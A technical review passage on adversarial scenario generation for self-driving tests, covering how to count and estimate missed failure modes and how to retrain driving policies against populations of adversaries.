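The same problem affects *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*. Its method, COSTER, picks a moment when the speeds of nearby traffic are hard to predict, places a new vehicle in contact with the target car and generates the new vehicle's path backwards in time. The standard deviation of the point of impact around the target car was 86 degrees, compared with 30 for Adv-BMT, which places the new vehicle at random. But just two kinds of crash, half at the very front of the car and half at the very back, would give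 a standard deviation of 90 degrees.

Nearly all of COSTER's extra spread comes from choosing where and when the cars touch, rather than from the model that fills in the path. In the paper's tests, replacing COSTER's placement with Adv-BMT's random placement cut the spread to 32 degrees, while replacing its path generator with Adv-BMT's gave 84 degrees.

COSTER creates only collisions between vehicles, and it may overlook dangers in steady traffic because it searches for moments when speeds are unpredictable. Its reported collision rate is 100 percent because it starts with the cars in contact. To find out which of these crashes expose a weakness in a driving policy, a tester would have to let that policy control the target car and react, then group the remaining crashes by their sequence of events.

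## Measuring how many failure modes were found and how many were missed

A tester can count the failure modes found by grouping the valid failures. To judge the search, the tester also needs to know how evenly the failures are spread over those modes, how far apart they are, and how many modes the search missed. The number missed is the hardest to establish because nobody knows how many failure modes a driving policy has. An archive, by contrast, has a fixed number of cells, so a program can calculate what share of them a search has filled.

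### Counting the modes

Kang and colleagues counted both crashes and kinds of crash for Roach, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive in the CARLA simulator. Each test is a list of 66 numbers that sets the route, the weather and the starting positions of the other vehicles. The six methods they compared choose these numbers before the run and don't steer any vehicle during it, so the results apply to trained adversaries only by analogy.

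A run counts as a crash if Roach collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. Some tests are impossible for any driver, so Kang and colleagues kept a crash only if a second driving policy, CaRL, completed the same test. This check also discards any real weakness that the two policies share. CaRL fails in 2.5 percent of random tests and Roach in 7.2 percent.

Each method ran for 12 hours, five times with different seeds. MDPFuzz concentrates on starting conditions where a small change has a large effect on Roach's reward. The quality-diversity method keeps an archive, the diffusion model generates unusual tests, and CureFuzz uses a curiosity bonus. SeqDivFuzz abandons a run early if it resembles earlier ones. These are the averages, with standard deviations worked out from the published percentages:

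| Method | Valid crashes | Clusters of crash behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDPFuzz | 291 ± 160 | 2.0 ± 0 |
| Quality-diversity | 195 ± 133 | 4.2 ± 2.8 |
| Diffusion model | 188 ± 18 | 10.4 ± 2.9 |
| Random testing | 157 ± 7 | 6.2 ± 0.4 |
| CureFuzz | 140 ± 58 | 7.4 ± 5.3 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 ± 52 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |

Except for the diffusion model, methods that found more crashes found them in fewer clusters. But many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. CureFuzz's lead of 1.2 clusters over random testing could easily be luck. The diffusion model's lead of 4.2 clusters is less likely to be luck, since its standard error over five runs is about 1.3.

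In the paper's text, SeqDivFuzz has the top score for varied crash behaviour on a two-legged walking robot, with 8 clusters. But according to the paper's table, 8 is the number of clusters of starting conditions, and the crashes themselves fell into only 2 clusters, compared with 15.8 for random testing.

### Why the lowest count is two

MDPFuzz's two groups of crashes may be a single group. Kang and colleagues took their clustering rule from *The Pursuit of Diversity*. Their program compresses each crash's recorded path to a few numbers, sorts the crashes into a chosen number of groups, and calculates a silhouette score from −1 to 1. The score compares each crash's distance to the rest of its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, so it can't be calculated for a single group. The program accepts a larger number of groups only if the score improves by at least 20 percent.

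A silhouette score needs at least two groups, so the rule has no way to compare two groups with one. The published results look as if two is the floor. Kang and colleagues report 36 averages, for six methods, three test problems and two kinds of clustering. Twenty of them are exactly 2.0 with no variation between seeds, and none is lower. (*The Pursuit of Diversity* does report a single kind of failure for its humanoid robot, but those searches typically found only one or two failures, too few to cluster.)

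The rule can also stop at two groups when there are many more. If two groups score 0.85, a larger number of groups would have to score 1.02 to be chosen, which is impossible. If the crashes form two well-separated families, such as rear-end and side impacts, the rule could therefore miss any number of modes within them.

A third problem is that the cluster count can be low even when the crashes are varied, if no gaps separate them into groups. Random testing spreads its starting conditions widely, yet the ones that led to crashes formed 2.0 clusters on all three test problems. Evenly spread conditions have no natural groups, so the program returns its minimum of two, as it would for a thousand copies of one crash. MDPFuzz probably did find a narrow range of crashes, but a tester would have to look at the recordings or the distances between the crashes to be sure.

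Kang and colleagues looked at four of the walking robot's falls. The two from one cluster were forward falls after an unstable step at low speed, and the two from the other were backward falls. This is encouraging, but four falls are too few to show that clusters generally match causes, and the example does not involve driving.

### How evenly the failures are spread

Suppose an adversary causes 1,000 crashes, of which 960 belong to one failure mode, 30 to a second and 10 to a third. The number of modes found is three, but someone who watched a few recordings at random would probably see only the first.

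Entropy measures this imbalance. Write p for the share of the crashes in each mode. The entropy H is

H = −(sum over modes of p × log p),

which here is 0.039 + 0.105 + 0.046 = 0.190. The effective number of modes is e^H, or about 1.2. It is the number of equally common modes that would have the same entropy. If the three modes were equally common, H would be 1.10 and the effective number would be exactly 3.

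Corso and colleagues found 25 crosswalk failures with their dissimilarity reward. These split into groups of 15, 4 and 6, which gives an effective number of 2.6 groups. With the standard reward, the effective number was 1.

A report should include both numbers, because a low effective number is a good warning of collapse but a poor summary of what an engineer has to repair. Ten crashes are plenty to investigate the third mode, which still needs repair even though the adversary seldom caused it. The shares also depend on how the adversary behaves, so they do not indicate how often each crash would happen on a real road.

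The result also depends on what the tester groups. *The Pursuit of Diversity* calculated entropy separately for the situations in which failures began and the paths that followed. For the self-driving car, the older search had slightly higher entropy than INDAGO-Nexus over situations (62 against 57), but much lower entropy over paths (34 against 72). The older search therefore varied the track about as much as INDAGO-Nexus did, but the paths the car took as it failed were much less varied.

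Comparing collections of different sizes requires one more adjustment. A random 100 of the 1,000 crashes above would contain 2.6 modes on average, because the rarest mode would be missing about a third of the time. To compare SeqDivFuzz's 77 crashes with MDPFuzz's 291, a tester could repeatedly draw 77 from the larger collection and count the modes in each draw. This procedure, which ecologists call rarefaction, separates the variety of the crashes from their number, although a tester with a fixed budget will still care about the total each method found.

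### How far apart they are

Two searches can have the same counts and evenness even though one finds crashes that differ much more from each other. The usual measure of this difference is the average distance between runs. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two runs before measuring the distance between them. A pause therefore adds little distance, which suits a tester who cares more about the order of events than their timing. Large distances, like varied impact angles and speeds, do not imply many causes.

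Researchers can also measure the distance between tests, whether or not the tests fail. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) does this with a different kind of entropy, based on the logarithm of the distance from each test to its tenth-nearest neighbour. In Cart Pole, one of the paper's tasks, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Four numbers describe each starting position, so the entropy rises by 4 × log 2, or about 2.8, when the typical distance doubles.

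On Cart Pole, random testing scored 0.21 and a quality-diversity search scored −4.35, which means the quality-diversity tests were only about a third as far from their neighbours as the random ones. The search found many failures but missed those that began with the cart almost still near the left end of its range. Lin and colleagues report that extra tests would hardly have helped, because once this search finds a failure, it concentrates on altering that failure.

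It was also slow to find its first Cart Pole failure, needing 1,617 tests on average over 20 repetitions, compared with 492 for random testing and 63 for Lin and colleagues' own method. Their method spreads its tests evenly but begins with the hardest starting positions, such as those with the pole already leaning and moving.

This result shows that an archive does not guarantee variety, but it does not show that archives generally fail to provide it. None of the four tasks involved driving in traffic. Lin and colleagues adapted the search's Cart Pole settings from a taxi task, and other settings might have worked better. The missing region is also shown in a plot of only one of the 20 runs. On Kang and colleagues' walking robot, a quality-diversity search found the most crash clusters, 16.4, though random testing was close behind.

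### Estimating how many modes are missing

The number of missed failures is easy to calculate when there is a fixed list to check against. Chi and colleagues used ROMAN to test the Apollo driving system against 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law, and it produced a violation of every clause. At intersections of two-way roads, two earlier tools, ABLE and LawBreaker, missed 3 and 8 clauses respectively. ROMAN's average number of violations there was only 8 percent higher than ABLE's, so comparing violation counts would have hidden most of the gap between them. But a list of traffic laws leaves out failures that don't break any law.

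The rare modes already found are the best evidence about modes that nobody has listed. Suppose a search has produced 200 failures in 12 modes, with four modes seen once and two seen twice.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode. Four of the 200 failures are the only examples of their modes, so each would have looked new to someone who had seen the other 199. The estimate is therefore 4/200, or 2 percent.

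Chao1 estimates the total number of modes. Write S for the number seen, n for the number of failures, f₁ for the number of modes seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice. The estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

which is 12 + 0.995 × 16/4, or about 16. Four modes are therefore probably missing.

Suppose, for example, that there are 11 rare modes, each of which turns up once in 200 failures on average. In a sample of 200 failures, about four of these modes will not appear at all, four will appear once, two will appear twice and one will appear more often. The numbers of modes seen once and twice therefore indicate how many were missed. If some of the missing modes are much rarer than this, there could be many more than four. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the same family of estimates to machine-learning systems in use, therefore treats Chao's formula as a lower bound.

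The two estimates are consistent because the missing quarter of the modes accounts for only 2 percent of the failures this adversary would cause. The 25 percent figure matters more for listing faults, and the 2 percent figure matters more for predicting the next crash.

Estimates from so few rare modes can change a lot with one more observation. If one of the two modes seen twice had appeared a third time, the Chao1 estimate would be 20 modes. If one of the modes seen once had appeared again instead, the estimate would be between 13 and 14.

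These estimates also depend on counting repeats correctly. A tester who removes near-duplicates first may reduce a mode with 50 similar crashes to one example, which makes it look rare. A grouping rule that is too fine has the same effect. *Teach-to-Crash* counted about 404 clusters in 409 collisions, so at least 399 clusters held a single collision, and Good–Turing would give about a 98 percent chance that the next collision falls in a new cluster.

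### Comparing two searches

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of a population, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of a second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

Suppose one search finds 10 failure modes, another finds 8, and they share 5. The second search found half of the modes that the first one found. If it also found half of all modes, the total is 8/0.5, or 16. The general formula is

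(modes in the first search × modes in the second) / modes in both.

The two searches found 13 modes between them, so three are missing.

The formula assumes that finding a mode in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. This is seldom true, because some weaknesses are easy for every method to find. Suppose there are six easy modes that both searches always find, and 20 hard ones that each search has a 10 percent chance of finding. Each search will find about eight modes, and about six of those will be found by both. The formula then gives an estimate between 10 and 11, although there are 26 modes in total.

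Two methods that specialise in different crashes cause the opposite error. They share few modes, so the estimate is too high. The low overlap between Kang and colleagues' methods can't be used in the formula because it is an overlap in starting conditions, and many starting conditions can expose the same weakness.

### A week of fuzzing

Software testers have tried these estimates on a much larger scale. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated testing a program as a survey of species and ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on a library that decodes images, counting each path through the code as one species.

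After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had come up once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would follow a new path was 7 in a million, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had come up once and 42 twice. By then AFL had found an estimated 98 percent of all paths, which implies a total of about 5,200.

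By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated on the first day. The final estimate was 5,408, so the 12-hour figure had probably been too high. The estimates were good enough to show that progress had slowed sharply, but not to certify how complete the search was to within a percentage point or two.

Part of the trouble is that AFL adapts by altering inputs that have reached new code, so the chance of finding each path changes as it runs. Böhme saw this in a separate forecast, made ten minutes into a run, that AFL would reach 71.7 percent of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark. AFL reached 83.3 percent.

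A driving adversary in training changes its behaviour even more. The tester should therefore stop training before making these estimates and sample many runs from the finished adversary. Failures saved during training are unsuitable because their frequencies reflect many different versions of the adversary.

The time since the last discovery is a worse guide. After 12 hours, AFL had found nothing new for 18 minutes. After 24 hours, it had made its latest discovery only 31 seconds earlier, even though discoveries had become much rarer.

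### Why a collapsed adversary looks complete

Suppose an adversary produces 1,000 copies of one crash. Good–Turing estimates a zero chance that the next failure will be a new mode, because no mode has appeared exactly once. Chao1 in the form above would divide by zero, because no mode has appeared exactly twice. A common variant for that case replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which also gives zero missing modes. If a second adversary has collapsed onto the same crash, capture–recapture estimates a total of 1 × 1/1 = 1 mode.

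All three estimates can be correct for the failures that the adversary can produce but wrong for the full set of failures that the car can have. *NOVA* (2026) explains, for AI systems that generate discoveries, that Good–Turing estimates the chance that another sample from the current generator will be new. Böhme makes a similar point about AFL, where the estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can generate.

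In Corso and colleagues' crosswalk search with the standard reward, for example, the estimated number of missing modes would have been zero, but at least two were missing.

A partial remedy is to count each training run once instead of counting each crash. Suppose a tester trains ten adversaries with different seeds, and each collapses onto one mode. Six find crash A, two find B, one finds C and one finds D. Two of the ten runs found a mode that no other run did, so the chance that an eleventh run will find a new mode is about 20 percent. The version of Chao's formula for this kind of data gives an estimate of 4 + 0.9 × 4/2, or about six modes in total. Counting every crash from the ten runs would have hidden the evidence of missed modes, because even C and D would have appeared hundreds of times.

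Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, suggest checking how much an estimate depends on what counts as one observation. Fuzzing studies often treat everything found in 15 minutes as one observation. If an estimate changes a lot when the interval is lengthened to 60 minutes, it is probably unreliable. A driving tester could compare estimates based on single training runs with estimates based on pairs of runs.

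Counting runs still cannot reveal a mode that the reward, the starting conditions or the simulator rules out for every seed.

### Deciding when to stop

Developers of driving software face a related problem when they collect traffic recordings. They need to know how many recorded situations are enough to conclude that no important type is missing. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, which is like working out how many packets of football stickers it takes to complete an album.

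Their program takes the frequencies of the known types, such as cut-ins and lane changes, and adds one imaginary type that nobody has seen. It then repeatedly draws situations at random to find how many it takes to see every type at least once. With 45 known highway types and an imaginary one that makes up 1 in 10,000 situations, 46,561 draws are enough in 99 percent of simulations. A developer who has 50,000 recordings and has found no new type could therefore stop looking for types at least that common. For a type ten times rarer, the number of draws needed rises to 512,982.

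Nearly all of the answer comes from the imaginary type. The chance of missing it in 46,561 draws is 0.9999^46,561, or just under 1 percent, whatever the other 45 types are. The guarantee also covers only one missing type. If 100 unknown types each made up 1 in 10,000 situations, the chance of missing at least one would be 61 percent. Good–Turing avoids this problem by estimating the combined share of all unseen types.

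Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four sets of frequencies, so the numbers illustrate the method but provide little evidence about real roads. They also warn that no number of recordings from flat country will reveal what happens in the mountains. The failures found by a collapsed adversary have an extreme form of the same bias.

Even a complete list of traffic types would not identify every failure mode, because a car may handle most cut-ins and fail in one. Hauer and colleagues treat how thoroughly to test each type as a separate question. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies their method to categories that a clustering program formed from highway data, so the result also depends on the clustering. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and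 Op den Camp (2024) distinguish between covering everything in a set of recordings and covering all the conditions in which the car is meant to drive.

Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, described ways to add scenarios but no established method for deciding when they had enough.

A tester who re-estimates the chance of an unseen failure after every batch, and stops as soon as the estimate falls below 1 percent, will sometimes stop because of a lucky batch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on this chance that allows for repeated checking. The limit holds at every step of the test at once with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, so the tester can check it as often as necessary and stop at any time.

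On records of AI coding agents, their limit was tighter than one based on Good–Turing, even when the Good–Turing limit made no allowance for repeated checks. The tester can choose what counts as unseen, as long as adding more failures to the record never turns a known failure into a new one. One of their suggestions, counting a failure as new if no repair made so far would prevent it, would suit driving well.

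The method needs independent tests drawn from the conditions the system will meet in use, or from a distribution with a known relation to them. Random simulated traffic can provide such tests if the traffic model is realistic. A trained adversary's runs could also be used after reweighting, if the probability of each run is known under both the adversary and ordinary traffic. However, reweighting can't account for crashes that the adversary never produces.

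### Planting faults

The estimates so far use the modes a search has found to infer the ones it missed. A tester could also plant known faults, for example by making the car ignore pedestrians who approach from the left or brake late on wet roads. Planting one fault helps explain why a search finds nothing new, and planting several gives a more direct estimate of the share of faults the search finds.

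Suppose the search finds seven of ten planted faults and 12 of the policy's own. If the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, the search finds about 70 percent of all faults, and the policy has about 17 of its own. This is capture–recapture, with planted faults in place of marked animals. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a related use in ordinary software, which treats small deliberate changes to a program as species and estimates how many of them testing could ever detect.

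A collapsed adversary rightly does badly on this test. If it keeps causing the same known crash, it will find none of the planted faults.

Planting the faults one at a time is usually better, although it requires a separate search for each. With all ten in place, the adversary may collapse onto the easiest, and the tester will learn little about the other nine. A fault planted alone competes only with the policy's own weaknesses, which is closer to the situation of a real undiscovered fault. The tester can confirm that the planted fault caused a crash by removing the fault and replaying the crash.

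The main weakness of this method is that it assumes planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant faults they can easily imagine, and those may be easier to find than a subtle error in a neural network. Faults taken from earlier versions of the same software are more realistic. The result is also uncertain when only a few faults are planted. If a search finds all ten, its true success rate for such faults could still plausibly be as low as 74 percent.

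Planted faults can also test the estimates. Liyanage and colleagues plan to try 12 estimators on artificial programs in which they know exactly how much code is reachable. They include some unreachable code so that an estimator that always returns 100 percent will be wrong. A driving tester could do the same by planting some faults that the adversary cannot trigger, such as an error that appears only in fog when the simulated weather is always clear. A good estimate of the findable faults should exclude these.

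### What to report

Every comparison of search methods should include random testing. Kang and colleagues note that many studies leave it out, although it found more crashes than every method except MDPFuzz on their two simpler problems. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a search found 12 modes because of its method or because it ran for a long time.

An entry for the example search might look like this:

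| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Grouping rule | Same order of events, ignoring timing; smallest possible count is 1 |
| Modes | 12 found, with the number of failures in each |
| Budget | 50,000 simulated runs, including training |
| Seeds | 10 training runs, with the modes each one found |
| Random baseline | 5 modes in 50,000 random runs, under the same rule |
| Validity rate | 200 of 260 failures avoidable, according to a second driving policy |
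| Overlap | 4 of the 5 modes from random testing also appear among the 12 |

The last row shows that random testing found a mode the adversary missed, so the total is at least 13, even if an estimate from the adversary's results alone is lower. If the tester also publishes the recordings, others can regroup the failures under a different rule and compare them with their own.

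## Retraining the driving policy and searching again

Engineers can use the failures from a search to retrain the driving policy. The retrained policy may fail in ways that the original did not, so the tester then has to search again. One full round goes like this:

1. Retrain the driving policy on a mix of ordinary traffic, the latest failures and the failures stored from earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the policy, replay every stored failure and run every stored adversary against it.
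3. Train a new adversary, starting from random weights, against the frozen policy.
4. Store any new valid failures along with the adversary that caused them, and start the next round.

Replaying old failures only tests whether they have been fixed, so finding new failure modes requires a new adversary. The old adversaries are also worth storing because they can adjust to the retrained car.

Retraining also helps with mode collapse. If an adversary has settled on crash A because it earns slightly more reward than crash B, retraining the driving policy to avoid A makes B the most rewarding crash, and the next adversary should find it. The tester doesn't have to write a description of A to exclude it.

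A policy that learns by imitation also needs an example of what it should have done. Seyam and colleagues found several escapes per attack on average, such as braking, swerving or accelerating past the other vehicle. They trained the policy on the one that left the most room.

### Fixing one crash can reopen another

Suppose retraining can change only how hard a car brakes when the vehicle ahead slows down, within a range of 4 to 8 metres per second squared. In crash A, the vehicle ahead stops suddenly, and the car hits it if the car brakes at less than 5. In crash B, another vehicle is following closely and hits the car if the car brakes at more than 7. Retraining rewards the car for leaving extra room, so training on A alone pushes the braking up to 8, and training on B alone pushes it down to 4.

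| Round | New adversary finds | Retrained on | Braking afterwards | Remaining crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A | 8 | B |
| 2, without a store | B | B | 4 | A |
| 2, with a store | B | A and B | 6 | None |

If nothing is stored from earlier rounds, the third round starts exactly where the first did, and the cycle can continue forever. Every round looks like a success because the car always beats the adversary it has just trained against.

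If A needed braking above 7 and B needed it below 5, no single setting would avoid both crashes. The store would still be useful, because engineers would see that the car has to account for the vehicle behind it.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, measured how badly retraining against one adversary can go. Their driving policy had learned from demonstrations to follow another car on a highway at a distance of about two seconds. The adversary drove the car ahead, with limits on its speed and acceleration that were meant to keep every crash avoidable. After retraining the policy in different ways, they trained five new adversaries against each version, for 2,500 episodes each:

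| Driving policy | Average gap in ordinary driving | Average collisions per new adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.0 seconds | 800 |
| Retrained against one fixed adversary | 3.3 seconds | 2,490 |
| The same, with no penalty for changing its driving | 21.1 seconds | 0 |
| Retrained against 1 adversary that kept learning | 2.0 seconds | 1,150 |
| Against 5 | 2.0 seconds | 456 |
| Against 25 | 2.0 seconds | 78 |
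| Against 50 | 2.0 seconds | 320 |

Retraining against one fixed adversary made the car about three times as vulnerable to new ones. The retrained car also crashed 55 times in ordinary driving, while the original never did. The version with no collisions stayed nearly 600 metres behind the car ahead on average, which is too far back to count as a fix.

The penalty in the table is proportional to the difference between the car's action and the action the original policy would have taken. It helps preserve the car's normal driving during retraining, as mixing in ordinary traffic does. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) changed the adversary instead. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, they found that the driving policy did better overall when the adversary's goals were only partly opposed to the policy's.

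Kuutti and colleagues cut collisions by 90 percent by training the driving policy against 25 adversaries. Training against 50 worked less well, possibly because they kept the total number of training episodes fixed, which left less practice against each adversary. The adversaries could only speed up or slow down in front of the car, so every crash was a rear-end collision. The experiment therefore supports using several adversaries, but it can't show whether training on several failure modes helps.

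### Training against a population

A year earlier, Vinitsky and colleagues had trained simulated robots against several adversaries at once. In their example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops. A single adversary that draws wind directions from a wide bell curve doesn't solve this, because the gusts cancel out over a run. With two adversaries, one blowing from the north and one from the south, the robot has to prepare for a steady wind from either direction.

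Write θ for the robot's network weights, φᵢ for those of adversary i, and R(θ, φᵢ) for the robot's expected total reward when the two meet. The robot adjusts θ to maximise

(1/n) × [R(θ, φ₁) + R(θ, φ₂) + … + R(θ, φₙ)],

while each adversary adjusts its own weights to minimise it. At the start of each run, the program picks one of the n adversaries with equal probability. The robot learns from every run, and each adversary learns only from its own.

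This objective doesn't reward the adversaries for differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random initial weights and noise in the training updates to produce variety, and they judged the result sufficient. Their judgment is more plausible here than it would be for a search against a fixed driving policy, because the robot keeps learning. But their evidence is the robots' scores, which don't measure how much the adversaries' attacks differed.

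These are the average rewards on test tasks with altered friction and mass:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Using three adversaries instead of one raised the reward by 75 percent for the Hopper, 7 percent for the Half-Cheetah and 2 percent for the Ant. The Hopper did best with three adversaries, among populations of up to eleven. As in the highway study, the total amount of practice was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less of it.

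The last column shows robots trained with random friction and mass but no adversary. This training had the advantage of varying the same properties as the tests, and it gave the best results for two of the three robots. The third, the Half-Cheetah, learned to run well on slippery ground at the expense of everything else.

Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped adversaries between training runs with different random seeds. A robot trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, while robots trained with three generally remained robust. This is a useful check, but an adversary trained against the finished robot would be a harder test, because the swapped adversaries had learned to attack a different robot.

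Sampling adversaries equally could also give a driving policy too little training on some crashes. If 24 of 25 adversaries cause crash A and one causes crash B, only 4 percent of the training runs prepare the policy for B. A tester can avoid this by first choosing a failure mode at random, then choosing an adversary that causes it.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran the harder test in two simple games. They gave every opponent as much training as the main player, so that a larger population didn't mean less practice for each. In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid tag each other with light beams, they compared this method with self-play, in which a policy trains against itself. New attackers needed almost twice as much training to beat a player that had faced 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. Each step of that player's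 training took about 80 times as much computing, and attackers that trained for longer still won.

In the simpler game, two opponents worked as well as 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, and ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different as possible. Driving researchers could try this by training each adversary to cause a different type of crash.

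### Double-oracle methods

A double-oracle method calculates how often to practise against each stored opponent. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) describes the original 2003 algorithm and a 2017 version, policy space response oracles, which uses reinforcement learning to train the policies.

In the braking example, suppose the store holds two cars, which brake at 4 and 8, and two adversaries, which cause crashes A and B. Each car loses to one adversary. The method first finds an equilibrium, a mix of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Here, each side picks each of its options half the time, so half the runs end in a crash.

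The method then trains a new policy for each side to do as well as possible against the other side's mix. A car that faces A and B equally often does best by braking at between 5 and 7, where neither adversary can make it crash. Once this car is in the store, the equilibrium always uses it.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which applies the method to computer-security alerts, stops when neither side's new policy improves on its current result. In driving, if the new adversary is too poorly trained to find a remaining crash, this rule stops the search early and the car looks safer than it is.

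Alternating rounds of attack and repair can also leave weaknesses. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers repeatedly trained a Go program to resist the latest adversary, but a newly trained adversary still beat the final version.

### Varied traffic and varied failures

Recent driving studies often train with varied traffic, but varied traffic doesn't necessarily reveal varied failures. Drivers who behave differently can all expose the same fault in the driving policy, or none if they are careful.

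In the August 2026 study *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen trained driving policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They varied the traffic by giving each car its own penalties for events such as crashing or leaving the road. This had the intended effect, as cars with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49 percent of collisions, while about 19 percent of random pairs of cars would include such a car.

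The finished policies still did badly on a standard set of CARLA routes, scoring about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with a network about ten times as large. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and found that in 16 percent of them, the car drove around the stop line in the oncoming lane. The training simulator penalised cars only for crossing the line, so any car could avoid the penalty this way, however carefully or carelessly it drove.

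Self-play can also teach cars to rely on each other's cooperation. No cars collided in 63 staged encounters at junctions, but in 59 percent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Cars with that habit might crash when they meet a separately trained adversary that does not give way.

Marvi and colleagues trained their policy among probing cars that tried to confuse it. In October 2026, they reported that the share of cases in which the car reached its goal without a collision rose from 97.97 to 99.12 percent on nuPlan and from 78.03 to 82.39 percent on Argoverse 2. They had not used either dataset for training.

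The result on held-out Waymo scenes is harder to interpret. Failures fell by 17 percent by the same score, but the separately reported collision rate rose by 17 percent, from 1.92 to 2.25 percent. The score of 99.41 percent and the collision rate of 2.25 percent add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be shares of the same runs.

The paper also reports 85 percent higher coverage for the policy's internal states. Marvi and colleagues reduced these states to three dimensions, divided the space into 8,000 cells and found that their policy used 35.7 percent of the cells, compared with 19.3 percent after ordinary self-play. The higher coverage may help explain why the policy does well on new roads, but it does not measure how many failure modes the probing cars found.

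*PCASim*, from May 2026, is closer to the procedure at the start of this section. Zhang and colleagues train an adversary with periodic resets, freeze it, train the driving policy against it and add the results to a collection of scenarios. These are the collision rates before and after the driving policy's training:

| Tested car's manoeuvre | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braking | 72.7% | 46.1% |
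| Lane change | 57.1% | 24.2% |
| Going straight | 73.3% | 46.6% |
| Turning | 80.0% | 42.8% |

The car's average crash rate fell from 71 to 40 percent. The total number of runs that reached the time limit without a collision rose from 12 to 29, and some of those cars may have avoided a crash by making little progress. The tests used the study's own collection of scenarios, and the paper reports no new adversary trained against the improved car.

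### Whether more varied failures make a safer policy

Training on dangerous scenes seems to help. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a policy trained only on recorded traffic did worst overall, crashing in 18.65 percent of normal scenes and 40.31 percent of adversarial ones. But training on dangerous scenes can also slow the car down. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested policies in ordinary Waymo scenes. Training with CAT, which bends the paths of recorded vehicles towards the tested car, gave a collision rate of 18 percent, compared with 23 percent after training on recordings alone, but the car drove 20 percent slower and completed less of its route. The paper's own method, which introduces adversarial scenes gradually, avoided this loss.

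Neither comparison isolates the effect of variety. Kang and colleagues come closer. They retrained their two-legged robot separately on each testing method's crashes, then tested it again with all six methods. Retraining on crashes from the quality-diversity search gave the largest gain when the same search was run again, with 41.5 percent fewer crashes. But random testing then found 15 percent more crashes than before, and MDPFuzz found 31 percent more. Only retraining on crashes from SeqDivFuzz improved the robot's results against every method, by 2 to 80 percent.

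SeqDivFuzz's crashes formed only two clusters of behaviour, compared with about 16 for the quality-diversity search, although they came from a wider range of starting conditions. Variety in how the robot fell therefore did not predict which repair would carry over to other tests. Variety in the starting conditions may have mattered more, but one experiment on a walking robot is weak evidence for that.

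Most of the driving experiments test the retrained car on scenes much like those it trained on. A lower crash rate on these scenes shows that the car learned from its failures, but it may have learned to handle only one style of attack. Some studies test more broadly. *RCG* (2025) tests each retrained policy on seven types of scenario, and Seyam and colleagues test in a simulator whose images are rendered differently from those in their training data.

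Researchers could measure the effect of training on more varied failures by retraining two copies of the same driving policy on 200 failures each. The first copy's failures would all come from a single failure mode, and the second's would come from ten modes, with 20 from each. The researchers would then train new adversaries of a different design against both copies, test both on failure modes left out of the retraining, and check each copy's speed and route completion in ordinary traffic.
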